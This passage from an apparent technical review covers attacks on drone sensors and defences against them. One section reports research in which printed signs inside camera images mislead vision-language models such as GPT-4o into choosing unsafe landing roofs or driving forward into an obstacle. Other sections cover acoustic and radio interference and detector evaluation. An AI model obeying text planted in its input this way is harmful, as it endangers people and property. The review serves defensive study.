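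The team also tried three published defences, using recorded video and simulation. PercepGuard checks whether the box has moved like a pedestrian over the last ten frames. It raised the alarm on 61 per cent of the ordinary attack patterns, but on only 3 per cent after the team redesigned the patterns to evade it. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate object detector and with the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 89 per cent to 52 per cent with redesigned patterns. A plain umbrella set it off more often, at 66 per cent, so an operator could not use it in rain. VisionGuard looks for unexpected changes in the drone's own motion, and it missed the attack at every setting the team tried. The team built the redesigned patterns for known tracking models and did not test them on the commercial drones.

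All three defences look for odd behaviour, so an attacker can evade them by making the attack look normal. A second measurement of distance is harder to fool. If the drone is 8 metres up and sees its target 30 degrees below the horizon, the target must be between 12 and 16 metres away, depending on whether the box sits on an umbrella two metres above the ground or on the person's feet. A box that implies 24 metres contradicts this. The check needs no new hardware, but it assumes flat ground and fails on slopes and stairs. A rangefinder avoids that assumption, but it adds some weight and needs a mount that keeps it pointed at the target. Stereo cameras also measure distance, but a projector can fool them at close range, as the table's 6-metre column shows.

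The drone can also compare changes in the box's size with its own movement. In one flight the Mini 4 Pro advanced at 5 metres per second. If the box had stayed the same size, the person would have had to be running away at 18 kilometres per hour, which is easy to rule out for someone standing under an umbrella. An attack that drew the drone in at walking pace would pass this check, so a tracking drone also needs to enforce a minimum distance using a sensor other than the tracking camera. Xie and colleagues tested none of these distance checks, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

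### Signs that a drone takes as instructions

Some experimental drones use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question and produces a written answer. For example, the mission computer might send it a picture of two roofs and a question about which is safer for an emergency landing. The model also processes any text in the picture, and may treat a sign on a roof as part of its instructions.

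In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for the wording and colours that made such signs most effective. They assumed an attacker who knows the drone's task and standing instructions and can try out signs on the same model beforehand. In the landing task, one roof was empty and the other, which had the sign, was crowded. In the search task, the drone had to find a particular police force's car, and the attacker put that force's name on a civilian car. The table gives the model's error rate on simulated pictures that the team had not used to design the signs.

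| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Find the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

In a separate simulation of a whole landing, a sign saying that a debris-strewn roof was safe led the drone to choose that roof in 92 per cent of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the clear roof. The only physical test used a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way. With printed signs, GPT-4o ordered the car forward in 88 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent without them. One of its answers mentioned that the car might hit something, then gave the sign as the reason for going ahead.

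Both models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. The choice of words mattered most. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words worked 26 per cent of the time in plain colours and 73 per cent in the best colours, while poorly chosen words worked 6 per cent of the time even in the best colours. A casual prankster would therefore do much worse than a patient attacker with access to the model.

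Burbano and colleagues propose filtering text out of pictures, training models to resist misleading signs, and adapting defences with mathematical guarantees, but they tested none of these. They also argue against making drones ignore all text, because a road worker's sign may carry a warning the drone needs.

One compromise is to let text make the drone more cautious but never less. The vaccine drone could then rule out a roof because of a "no landing" sign, but it would ignore a "safe to land" sign and would still have to find the roof on its list of approved sites and check by measurement that the surface was clear. The drawback is that anyone could keep the drone away from the clinic with a "no landing" sign.

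The mission computer can also blank all the text in a picture and query the model again. If the answer changes, the text determined it, and the operator should check the picture. This doubles the number of queries and works only if the software finds all the text. A list of suspicious English phrases would not be enough, since the team's signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Blanking also does little for the police car, because the drone has to look for the lettering. The drone then needs another cue, such as the make of the car, or a person to confirm the match.

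### How sound shakes a gyroscope

The small gyroscopes in drones contain a tiny mass that vibrates constantly along one line. When the drone turns, the mass also moves sideways, and the chip converts that movement into a rate of rotation. An accelerometer measures how far a similar mass moves against a spring. Sound at the natural frequency of either mass can shake it, and the chip then registers motion that isn't happening.

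Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, first showed that sound could bring down a drone by making its gyroscope resonate. According to Discover Magazine, seven of the 15 types of gyroscope they tested resonated, and a drone with a speaker attached to it dropped to the ground. The researchers estimated that a sound of 140 decibels could do the same from about 40 metres, but aiming at a moving drone was difficult. They also built an archway of speakers, but the drone flew through it too quickly for it to work, according to CIO.

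A single steady tone disrupts a drone without steering it. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains that the false rotation caused by the tone alternates between positive and negative. Later researchers learned to adjust the sound so that the error is mostly in one direction.

An autopilot's filters ought to remove such a rapid vibration. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, worked out why they don't. PX4 reads the sensor 250 times a second. A 5,040 Hz vibration completes 20.16 cycles between readings, so the readings trace out a much slower wave:

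5,040 − 20 × 250 = 40 Hz

A filter that blocks everything above 30 Hz would remove most of this false signal if the readings came at perfectly regular intervals. The team found that the intervals on a real drone varied by about 103 microseconds (one standard deviation). That is about half of the 198 microseconds that one cycle lasts at 5,040 Hz, so each reading samples the wave at a nearly random point. The false signal then spreads over all frequencies, including the low ones that the autopilot needs for control.

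To confirm this, the team fed simulated resonance into the software of a real drone hovering at two metres. The drone crashed when the false signal included the normal timing errors and kept flying when the team removed them. The result also counts against an older proposal to read the sensors at random moments, because random timing makes the drone harder to steer with sound but easier to crash.

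### Comparing unlike sensors and cleaning the signal

The simplest check for acoustic interference is to carry two inertial sensors of different makes, because they usually resonate at different frequencies, while two identical sensors may fail together. If only one measures violent shaking, sound is a plausible cause. A damaged propeller can produce the same reading on a single sensor, but it shakes both. The second sensor is inexpensive, but when the two disagree, the drone needs a third source, such as the camera, to determine which is wrong. An attacker who plays several tones could still disturb both sensors at once.

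Foam or a casing around the sensors weakens the sound that reaches them, but it adds weight and traps heat, and a loud enough sound may still get through.

Jeong and colleagues built UnRocker, which repairs the readings by passing the last 256 of them, about one second's worth, through a denoising neural network. They trained it on pairs of clean and disturbed signals recorded in simulated flights. The table shows the error (standard deviation) under the strongest interference they tried.

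| | Accelerometer error | Gyroscope error |
|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 56.6 m/s² | 2.83 rad/s |
| After cleaning, simulated flights | 0.08–1.04 m/s² | 0.01–0.29 rad/s |
| After cleaning, real flight data | 2.2–4.1 m/s² | 0.04–0.10 rad/s |
| Lowest error that crashed both test drones | 35.4 m/s² | 1.41 rad/s |

The error in the cleaned readings is well below the level that caused crashes, even on real flight data. But an accelerometer error of 2 to 4 metres per second squared is between a fifth and two fifths of gravity, so the cleaned readings may be good enough to keep a drone in the air but not for dead reckoning. The method also needs a separately trained network for each sensor, axis and type of drone. Unlike comparing sensors, it can still work when sound has disturbed all of them.

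### Sound that moves the camera

The newest acoustic work combines the two weaknesses. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses its own gyroscope to hold the camera steady. If sound makes that gyroscope falsely report a turn to the left, the gimbal turns right to cancel it, and the picture sweeps sideways. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) timed these sweeps to make the tracking software lose its target and start tracking another person nearby.

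In simulation, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75 per cent of runs and lost both targets in another 19 per cent. In ten trials with a commercial drone hovering at about 5 metres, it switched in six and lost its target in two more. For these flights the team fixed a sound source and a motion sensor to the gimbal, so an attacker would need access to the drone beforehand. They also succeeded without contact, but only on a bench with the speaker about ten centimetres from the gimbal. Nobody has yet shown the attack on a flying drone from a distance.

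Better trackers, which recognise a target by its appearance, switched to the second person more often than those that rely on the target's motion, because they found that person more reliably. Raising the camera's frame rate from 30 to 60 frames per second reduced the attack's success rate, because the picture moved less between frames.

Li and colleagues see promise in comparing the camera's picture with the gimbal's gyroscope readings. During the attack, the gyroscope readings indicate a nearly steady camera while the picture shows it turning. The check needs only software, but the team has not tested it, and an attacker who can also spoof the camera could make the two agree. The team is less hopeful about recent detectors such as VIMU and MARS, which predict inertial readings from a model of the aircraft, because friction and complex control software make a gimbal hard to model. Another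 recent detector, Gyro-Mag, compares readings from different kinds of sensors, which many gimbals don't have.

Losing a target is weak evidence of an attack. One of the trackers lost its target in 75 per cent of runs in simulated gusts with no sound. If the camera image doesn't match the gyroscope reading, the drone can limit how fast the gimbal turns. Li and colleagues found that this lowers the attack's success rate, though it also makes fast targets harder to follow.

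### Radio interference inside the drone

Strong radio waves can disturb the wiring between the inertial sensors and the autopilot, so that the autopilot receives corrupted readings even though the sensors are measuring correctly. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) found that the control board acts as an unintended antenna, and that each model of board is most sensitive at a particular frequency, whichever sensor is connected to it.

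Using different types of sensors does not protect against this interference if they share the affected wiring. In the tests, the gyroscope, accelerometer, compass and barometer all failed together, and the motor commands went wrong within 0.025 seconds. In a PX4 simulation, a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground after 1.07 seconds, the same time as a dropped stone.

The team has shown the attack working only at close range. They disabled a home-built drone in a test frame from 2.4 metres, but a commercial Pixhawk 4 board needed 100 watts at half a metre. They estimate that reaching such a board from 100 metres would take about 150 kilowatts, and a DJI board about 310 kilowatts. They have not tested this outdoors. In *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, they explain that even a full indoor test was impractical because the law required a shielded chamber, which also blocked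 GPS. Without GPS, the Pixhawk drone could not hover and the DJI drone needed at least 15 metres of height.

When several different kinds of sensor go wrong at the same instant, the problem is probably in the wiring they share. A checksum on each reading would let the autopilot discard corrupted values but not replace them. Jang and colleagues point out that existing detectors are too slow. The control-invariant method from the last section needs 80 readings, and SAVIOR needs an extra 0.2 seconds of processing. Even an instant alarm would help little if the autopilot had no good readings left to use.

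Prevention therefore matters more than detection. Wrapping the control board in aluminium foil stopped the interference in the team's experiments. A production drone would need more carefully designed shielding, because metal adds cost, holds in heat, disturbs the compass and can block the drone's own radios. A second control board of a different design, with its own sensors and wiring, might keep working at a frequency that disables the first, but it would add weight, and nobody in these studies has tried it.

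## Using learned detectors and deciding when an alarm justifies action

Each check described so far compares a few quantities with a limit an engineer chose. A learned detector infers from recorded flights how commands, flight modes and sensor readings normally go together, so it can react to combinations that no rule covers. Like the simpler checks, it sometimes raises false alarms, so the designer must decide in advance how much evidence the drone needs before it changes its flight.

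Some detectors learn only from normal flights. They predict the next readings and raise an alarm when the real ones differ too much. Others, such as DUDE-IDS from the University of North Texas, learn from labelled examples of normal flight and of particular attacks, and give new data a score for each category.

### How DUDE-IDS works

*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) describes a program that runs on the mission computer and examines the MAVLink messages between that computer and the autopilot.

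1. The program keeps track of whether the drone is idle, armed, taking off, on its mission, landing, disarmed or in an error state. A table lists the events that can move it from one state to another.
2. It turns each message into a row of about 60 to 80 numbers. These cover the message's direction, length, sequence number, sender and type, the drone's current and previous states, and the values in the command, such as a target height.
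3. It collects the messages into windows of 20 and starts a new window every five messages.
4. A recurrent neural network reads each window in order, carrying a memory from one message to the next. This type of network, called LSTM (long short-term memory), learns during training what to keep in that memory and what to drop. It gives the window five scores that add up to 1, for normal flight, GPS spoofing, commands altered on the way, replayed messages and a flood of messages.
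5. If an attack has the highest score, the program raises an alert, discards the suspect command or data, and orders the autopilot to take a safe action such as returning or landing.

Suppose an outsider replays an old take-off command while the drone is on its mission. The format is correct, but this command hardly ever came in that state during the training flights, so the network might give the window 0.05 for normal flight and 0.90 for replay. Tufekci and Tunc say that the program also monitors sensor readings, but how it handles them is less clear because their list of inputs gives details only for the messages, the states and the command values.

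The team recorded about 500,000 messages in 100 to 120 minutes of flight, or 70 to 80 a second, so a window takes about a quarter of a second to fill. Tufekci and Tunc estimate a detection delay of 225 to 275 milliseconds, which covers filling one window and scoring it in up to 25 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. One window is enough to detect an odd command but not a slow drift. A false position drifting at 0.3 metres per second moves only about 8 centimetres in that time, and the network retains no memory of messages from before the window.

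On the Raspberry Pi, the program also used 3.5 of the four processor cores and raised power consumption from 2.75 to about 5.1 watts. On a Jetson Nano, a similar board with a graphics processor, it used one of four cores. A delivery drone that also runs camera software would probably need the more powerful Jetson Nano.

### The 98 per cent result

Tufekci and Tunc tested the program on a home-built drone. They flew five scenarios, one normal and four with attacks, ten times each. They trained the network on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, which it classified with 98.08 per cent accuracy. A convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns, reached 96.45 per cent.

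Accuracy can be high even when a detector misses attacks, so researchers usually report three other scores as well. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because there are several classes, the researchers score each one separately and average the results. An undertrained version of the DUDE-IDS network scored 80.77 per cent for accuracy and 0.7218 for F1. A program that always gave the same answer would get exactly these scores if that answer were right for 80.77 per cent of the test data. The finished network is therefore 17 percentage points better than one that detects nothing.

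Its precision of 0.9620 and F1 of 0.9713 are consistent with a network that classifies everything correctly except one rare class, about 2 per cent of the data, which it always labels as the most common class. If that happened, the network missed one kind of attack completely. Other patterns of error could produce similar averages, and Tufekci and Tunc do not report results for each class, so this explanation cannot be confirmed. They also name a simple rule-based check of the state table as a comparison but report no score for it, so it is unknown how much the network adds to the table.

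Another result casts doubt on the test. When the network learned ten times faster, it scored 100 per cent on the test data, but Tufekci and Tunc rejected that version because it had probably memorised its examples and would fail on new flights. If a network can get a perfect score by memorising, the test cannot show whether the version they chose had also memorised its examples.

### Splitting by window and by flight

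Memorising can pay off when the test data are nearly the same as the training data. According to *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), neighbouring windows of length L that start s readings apart share this fraction of their contents:

(L − s) / L

Consecutive windows in DUDE-IDS overlap by (20 − 5)/20, or 75 per cent. If a researcher randomly assigns 80 per cent of the windows to training and 20 per cent to testing, only 4 per cent of test windows have both neighbours in the test set, and the other 96 per cent have at least one near-copy in the training set. Tufekci and Tunc do not state whether they kept all the windows from each flight in the same set.

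Even when windows from one flight don't overlap, they have the same wind, battery, radio noise and sensor errors, so a network can learn to recognise the flight instead of the attack. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured this effect on software that tells two drone models apart by their radio signals, using four recordings of each. The F1 score was 0.74 when segments of the same recording appeared in both training and testing, but 0.46, no better than guessing, when whole recordings were held out. In a simulated task where no method could exceed 65 per cent accuracy on new recordings, splitting by segment still produced scores near 100 per cent.

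The loss is sometimes smaller. *EchoHawk* (2026) reports that, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detection rate of one model that listens for drones fell from 93.7 to 87.5 per cent after the researchers separated the recording sessions. Because the loss varies, no fixed deduction can correct an inflated score. The problem is also common, and *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) found random splits to be a recurring weakness in studies of intrusion detection for industrial control systems.

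Training on the early part of each recording and testing on the late part removes most near-copies. However, *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) warns that a detector can still learn to recognise the session if each type of attack is recorded in its own session. The DUDE-IDS team flew each attack as a separate scenario. If their attack software always used the same unusual sender number, for example, the network could have learned that number, and an attacker using a different one would get past it. A better data set would contain normal flight and several attacks within the same flights, and the test would use whole flights from other days and places.

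### Whole flights, added attacks and simulators

A team at East Texas A&M University held out 22 whole flights for testing from a public data set of 96 real flights, according to *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026), an article from the university's press office. Of the 96 flights, 42 were normal and 54 were under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, and others changed the false location over time.

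The team's models used only the speed, direction and duration of the drone's movements, not GPS readings. The best of the eight models had already been trained on large amounts of other data recorded over time, and the team trained only an added part that classified short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal. Given ten consecutive readings, a model called Chronos scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that, like F1, balances missed attacks against false alarms.

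This is better evidence than a higher score from a random split. However, the score is calculated over short stretches of only 22 separate flights, too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A detector that uses only the drone's movement also can't detect spoofing until it changes that movement, and a slow drift can look like the effect of a light breeze. The detector has so far been run on recordings, and running it in flight is a next step.

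GTF-MAD has the highest score of the three detectors. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* (Chen, Zhou and Xue, 2026) describes it as a network that learns which sensor readings usually change together and at what frequencies. It predicts the next readings and raises an alarm when the actual readings differ from the prediction by more than a threshold. The team recorded real indoor flights, then used software to add errors to one axis of the gyroscope data.

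| Error added to the gyroscope | F1 score | Share of clean readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 99.71% | 0.9% |
| Slowly growing offset | 95.95% | 6.2% |
| Frozen reading | 99.38% | 1.0% |

For the growing offset, the next best network had an F1 of 95.73 per cent, so the improvement is tiny. A separate trend test helped more with such drifts. At a medium rate of drift, it raised the alarm after 39 readings, while a moving average took 119. Chen and colleagues did not compare the trend test with the cumulative-sum test, which is designed for this task.

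An F1 score also depends on how common attacks are in the test. The published figures imply that about 61 per cent of the readings in the constant-offset test were under attack. If only 1 per cent had been, a detector with the same error rates would have had an F1 of about 69 per cent. These results also conflict with the paper's figure for the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. This area is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. A detector that catches nearly every attacked reading and flags 0.9 per cent of clean ones must have an area of at least 0.99, but Chen and colleagues report 0.87.

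Adding errors to a recording also leaves out the drone's reaction. In a real attack, the autopilot would respond to the false rotation by tilting the aircraft, which would change the accelerometer readings and the satellite-derived position. In the edited recording, the other sensors' readings still come from an undisturbed flight.

Simulators produce a similar gap because they usually simplify wind and sensor noise. The denoising network UnRocker, for example, left larger accelerometer errors in real flight data than in simulated data. *DeepSpoofNet*, which presents a spoofing detector with 99.25 per cent accuracy, lists many earlier detectors tested only on simulated data. It also describes a network by Jullian and colleagues that scored 99.93 per cent on one data set and 83.23 per cent on the Texas recordings of spoofed signals.

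| Detector | Source of the attacks | Data held out for testing | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUDE-IDS | Radio attacks on a home-built drone | 20% of the data, with no stated separation by flight | 98.08% accuracy |
| East Texas A&M (Chronos) | Controlled spoofing of real flights | 22 whole flights | 97.5% on a balanced measure |
| GTF-MAD | Errors added to recordings of real flights | One tenth of the windows | 99.71% F1 |

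The lowest score comes from the most realistic test. An operator choosing a detector should ask for results on whole flights not used in training, preferably with the operator's own type of drone.

### From a score to a number of alarms

Even an honest score says little about how often an alarm will be real. If a detector gives one result a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean windows, it produces

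3,600 × 0.01 = 36 false alarms an hour

An operator supervising six such drones would get a false alarm about every 17 seconds. If errors in different windows were independent, the detector could flag no more than about one clean window in 90,000 if false alarms were to affect only 2 per cent of half-hour flights.

Attacks are also rare in most places. Suppose that one flight in 10,000 is attacked, and that a detector catches 98 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean flights. In a million flights:

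- There are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 98.
- There are 999,900 clean flights, and the detector flags 19,998.
- Of the 20,096 alarms, 98 are real, which is about one in 205.

The same calculation is easier to extend in the form of odds, which compare the number of attacked flights with the number of clean ones:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of attacks caught / share of clean flights flagged)

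Here the last factor is 98/2 = 49, so the alarm raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 204. Near a border where interference affects one flight in 20, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same alarm raises the chance of an attack to 72 per cent. The drone could therefore respond more readily there, but it should take its local risk estimate from data loaded before take-off, because the position it would use to look up the risk may be false.

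A second check helps greatly if it fails for different reasons than the detector does. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of real attacks and only 1 per cent of the detector's false alarms. A confirmation then multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. In the one-in-10,000 case, this raises the chance of an attack from about 0.5 per cent to 31 per cent.

### Repeated alarms from one sensor

Repeated alarms from the same detector can share a single cause. A compass error that sets off one alarm, for example, is still there a second later and sets off another. If every clean flight that triggers one alarm would also trigger the next two, the extra alarms add no information, and the chance of an attack stays at 0.5 per cent. Treating the three alarms as independent would multiply the odds by 49 three times and wrongly raise that chance to 92 per cent.

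Overlapping windows make the repetition worse. In DUDE-IDS, each message appears in four successive windows, so one odd message can cause four alarms in about a fifth of a second. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) measured the effect of overlap on recordings of people's movements. A 75 per cent overlap gave nearly four times as many windows as no overlap, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information for comparing two classifiers.

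Waiting for several alarms in a row still helps to filter out brief, random noise. If a detector gives false alarms in 1 per cent of one-second windows and the errors are unrelated, three in a row would occur only about once in 280 hours. Errors that persist from one window to the next would make such runs more frequent.

Two sensors can also give wrong readings for the same reason, as when one transmitter deceives two satellite receivers. A suspected error in the satellite position therefore needs confirmation from a measurement that neither the false signal nor the navigation filter has influenced, such as the raw speed from the downward camera. If a learned detector already uses the camera's data, the camera cannot independently confirm that detector's alarm.

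### A graded response

How much evidence an action needs depends on its cost. If an action costs c whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a loss of L when it is, the action is worthwhile when

chance of an attack > c / L

Suppose an undetected attack would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A precaution that causes a loss of 1 unit is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.1 per cent. Abandoning the delivery, with a loss of 100 units, is worthwhile above 10 per cent, and landing at once in an unprepared place, with a loss of 500 units, is worthwhile above 50 per cent. In the example, the first alarm (0.5 per cent) justifies the precaution, and independent confirmation (31 per cent) justifies abandoning the delivery but not landing at once. The losses are invented, and each operator has to supply their own.

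This leads to a scheme with four stages.

| Stage | Evidence needed | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | One check exceeds its limit | Keeps to its route, saves detailed logs, blocks any automatic reset to the suspect position and starts a second check |
| Confirmation | An independent sensor shows an error of similar size and direction | Alerts the operator and stops relying on the suspect sensor |
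| Action | Confirmation, plus enough risk to outweigh the cost of acting | Carries out the response chosen before the flight |
| Restored trust | Lasting agreement with an independent reference | Brings the sensor back gradually and tells the operator |

A learned detector might raise the first suspicion by flagging the vaccine drone's movement. The mission computer then compares the satellite speed with the camera speed. If the satellite speed is 0.3 metres per second too high towards the east and the position is also moving east relative to landmarks, the suspicion is confirmed. If the two speeds agree, the drone keeps monitoring them, because a slower drift may take longer to show.

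The second check needs a deadline. During a false drift of 0.3 metres per second, ten seconds of checking adds only 3 metres of position error. Interference with the sensors that keep the drone level leaves no time for a second check, so the autopilot has to switch to any working backup at once. If fog or water prevents the camera check, interference is neither confirmed nor ruled out. The drone can then keep further from obstacles and boundaries, and the operator can decide whether to continue.

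DUDE-IDS responds to an alarm by immediately discarding the command and ordering a return or landing. A false alarm could then block the operator's own order, and an outsider who learned how to trigger the detector could end flights at will. A return that relies on satellite positions would also be the wrong response if those positions were spoofed. Until a learned detector has shown a low false alarm rate on whole flights, its alarm is better used to start the second check. A rule that refuses an invalid command can still act immediately, because it affects only that command.

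Restoring trust in a sensor should require more than the absence of an alarm, because the innovations can shrink while an attack continues. A reasonable rule would require the satellite position to match a recognised landmark, and the satellite and camera speeds to agree for a minute that includes a turn. The limit for ending an alarm should also be stricter than the limit for starting one, so that readings near the threshold do not repeatedly switch the sensor on and off. After a second confirmed alarm in the same flight, the drone could stop using the sensor until it lands.

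Tufekci and Tunc suggest retraining the detector with recent logs of harmless flights, since weather and new equipment change the readings in normal flight. But if a log contains an undetected slow attack, the retrained detector may classify the resulting drift as normal. Whoever retrains the detector should first compare each log with an independent record of the route.

### How people respond to alarms

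A person watching the drone's camera picture can help confirm an alarm. In a simulator experiment, 36 people each supervised three drones in one session and six in another. They received messages that a drone might have been hacked, nearly half of which were false, and checked them by comparing the camera view with the drone's position on the map. They recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and dismissed 84 per cent of the false messages. They did not do measurably worse with six drones than with three.

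These results are good for people with little training, but they don't solve the problem of rare attacks. If only one alarm in 205 were real, people with the same error rates would still approve about 42 false alarms for every real one. They might also do worse after hundreds of false alarms, because they would expect the next one to be false too. The attacks in the experiment were fairly obvious, since each one turned the drone by at least 30 degrees. A gradual drift would be harder to see.

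People who took longer to decide were right less often, perhaps because the harder cases took longer. Distinctive road patterns were the most useful landmarks, with 86 per cent of decisions correct, compared with about 80 per cent for coastlines and special buildings. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) found that operators used two main strategies to compare the camera view with the map, with no significant difference between the strategies in how often operators detected attacks correctly. An alert can therefore show operators the evidence clearly without making them follow one fixed procedure.

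Without an alert, people can take a long time to respond. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft and falsified its distance, heading or speed readings without warning them. The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, and all of them appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 700 metres in that time.

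The average was 52 seconds for beginners and 42 for the most experienced students. The published statistics do not show that experience made the difference, because the statistical test appears to compare the group numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so attentive pilots had a clue that a real attack might remove. Durieux and colleagues think alarms would probably have helped the pilots find the cause, but they did not test this.

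A useful alert would describe the disagreement and suggest a check, for example, "Satellite position is drifting east relative to the camera. Compare the road below with the map." It should show the camera picture beside the map, with the nearest distinctive road marked. The message "GPS fault" would encourage the mistake the student pilots made. "GPS spoofing detected" would be too strong a conclusion to draw from a first alarm.

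The system should log suspicions or show them on an unobtrusive status display, and interrupt the operator only for confirmed or urgent problems. Each alert should also include what the drone will do next and when, because an operator who needs 47 seconds to respond cannot be the only safeguard against an attack that becomes dangerous in ten seconds.

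## Flying on without the distrusted sensor

Once a second measurement confirms that a sensor is wrong, the autopilot has to fly on with the remaining sensors. It also has to correct its state estimate, because the navigation filter may have used the false readings for many seconds before the alarm.

### The first seconds

A drone that loses its attitude estimate can hit the ground in about a second. If only the position is wrong, it usually has more time, unless it is close to an obstacle. The autopilot should therefore secure attitude first, then height, then speed, and position last.

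*REFLEX* (2026) describes an earlier method for recovering a drone that has lost its camera-based estimate. The drone first levels itself with its inertial sensors and steadies its height with a downward rangefinder. It then restarts the visual estimate and gradually returns to controlling speed and position. It moves to the next stage only when its motion is within set limits and the estimate it needs is available.

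The parallel filters in PX4 help find a faulty inertial unit or compass, because each filter pairs a different combination of inertial unit and compass. Two inertial units and two compasses give four filters. If both filters that use the second inertial unit become inconsistent, that unit is the likely cause, and PX4 switches to a filter without it. With three or more inertial units, PX4 can isolate a large gyroscope error faster by selecting the median. The drone still needs an outside comparison, such as the camera check, to identify a false satellite position.

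Removing a sensor means cutting every route by which it affects the estimate. PX4 uses satellite height to estimate the barometer's bias, and satellite velocity for a backup estimate of heading. If a designer cuts off only the satellite position, a false signal can still affect height and heading. A barometer bias the filter learned during the attack also remains after the false signal ends.

The filter can also reject good readings because its own estimate is bad. In the high-speed collisions that *REFLEX* studied, PX4's filter rejected valid external velocity measurements. The same could happen after an attack, so the autopilot should raise the filter's uncertainty when it removes a sensor, which widens the gates for the sound sensors. When the estimate then jumps to a better value, the autopilot should at first shift its target by the same amount so that the drone doesn't lunge.

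### What a late alarm leaves behind

Suppose a false position drifts east at 0.3 metres per second while the drone tries to hover, and the cumulative-sum test raises the alarm after 13 seconds. By then the drone has moved 4 metres west. If the filter has followed the false signal, its velocity estimate is close to zero although the drone is still moving west at 0.3 metres per second. If the autopilot drops the satellite signal and changes nothing else, this error carries the drone another 18 metres in the next minute. The false drift may also have corrupted the filter's estimates of wind and accelerometer bias, which it continues to use.

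The autopilot can go back to a state it saved before the attack and recalculate everything since then without the suspect sensor. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called DeLorean that does this. It saves the vehicle's states in successive time windows, and when an alarm sounds, it discards the current window and uses the previous one. In the team's tests, an attack on GPS alone could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds, so they made the windows about that long.

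Some states in the saved window can still be corrupted. For example, if windows last 16 seconds and the alarm comes 36 seconds into the flight, a drift that took 13 seconds to detect began at 23 seconds, nearly halfway through the previous window. The last state in that window, at 32 seconds, is already off by 2.7 metres, but the first, at 16 seconds, is sound. Something similar happened when Dash and colleagues simulated a gradually growing attack. The attack began at 10 seconds and was detected at 25, when the drone was 3.28 metres off its path and the saved states were corrupted. The drone still recovered because the error was small.

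Restarting from the oldest saved state is safer but leaves a longer gap to fill. In the example, the autopilot has to recalculate 20 seconds of flight. If it uses only an accelerometer that reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, that adds 10 metres of position error, more than the 4 metres the restart was meant to remove. The restart helps only if saved readings from a reliable sensor, such as an optical flow sensor, fill the gap more accurately.

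PX4 already buffers recent readings so that it can combine them at the right time, but this buffer only needs to cover the delay of the slowest sensor. A restart needs a much longer record that also includes the estimated biases and wind. Memory is not much of an obstacle, because DeLorean's records took about half a megabyte.

### How quickly dead reckoning drifts

Without an outside reference, the position error after t seconds is

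error = e + u × t + ½ × b × t²

where e is the position error at the start, u is the speed error and b is a constant error in the measured acceleration. The table shows what each source of error adds.

| Time | Accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² | Starting speed error of 0.3 m/s | Tilt error of 1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2.5 m | 3 m | 9 m |
| 30 s | 23 m | 9 m | 77 m |
| 60 s | 90 m | 18 m | 310 m |
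| 120 s | 360 m | 36 m | 1,200 m |

Tilt matters so much because gravity is far stronger than the accelerations the filter measures. If the attitude estimate is off by 1 degree, the filter counts 0.17 metres per second squared of gravity as sideways acceleration. An error of 0.3 degrees has the same effect as the accelerometer error in the table. A designer who wants longer dead reckoning may therefore gain more from a steadier gyroscope than from a better accelerometer.

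### Other sources of speed and position

Speed data slows the growth of the drone's position error, but only position data stops it, as in an undetected attack. The errors below are worked examples for a drone cruising at 15 metres per second, not measurements.

| Source | What it corrects | Example of its error after one minute | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | Speed over the ground | 18 m, if the measured height is 2% wrong | Water, darkness, poor texture, no valid height |
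| Visual-inertial odometry | Movement and rotation since the start | 9 m, if the measured distance is 1% wrong | Blur, glare, a blocked camera, a featureless scene |
| Terrain or map matching | Position | The error of the latest match | Snow, uniform fields, an outdated map |
| Airspeed | Speed through the air | 120 m, if the wind changes by 2 m/s | Changing wind, low airspeed |

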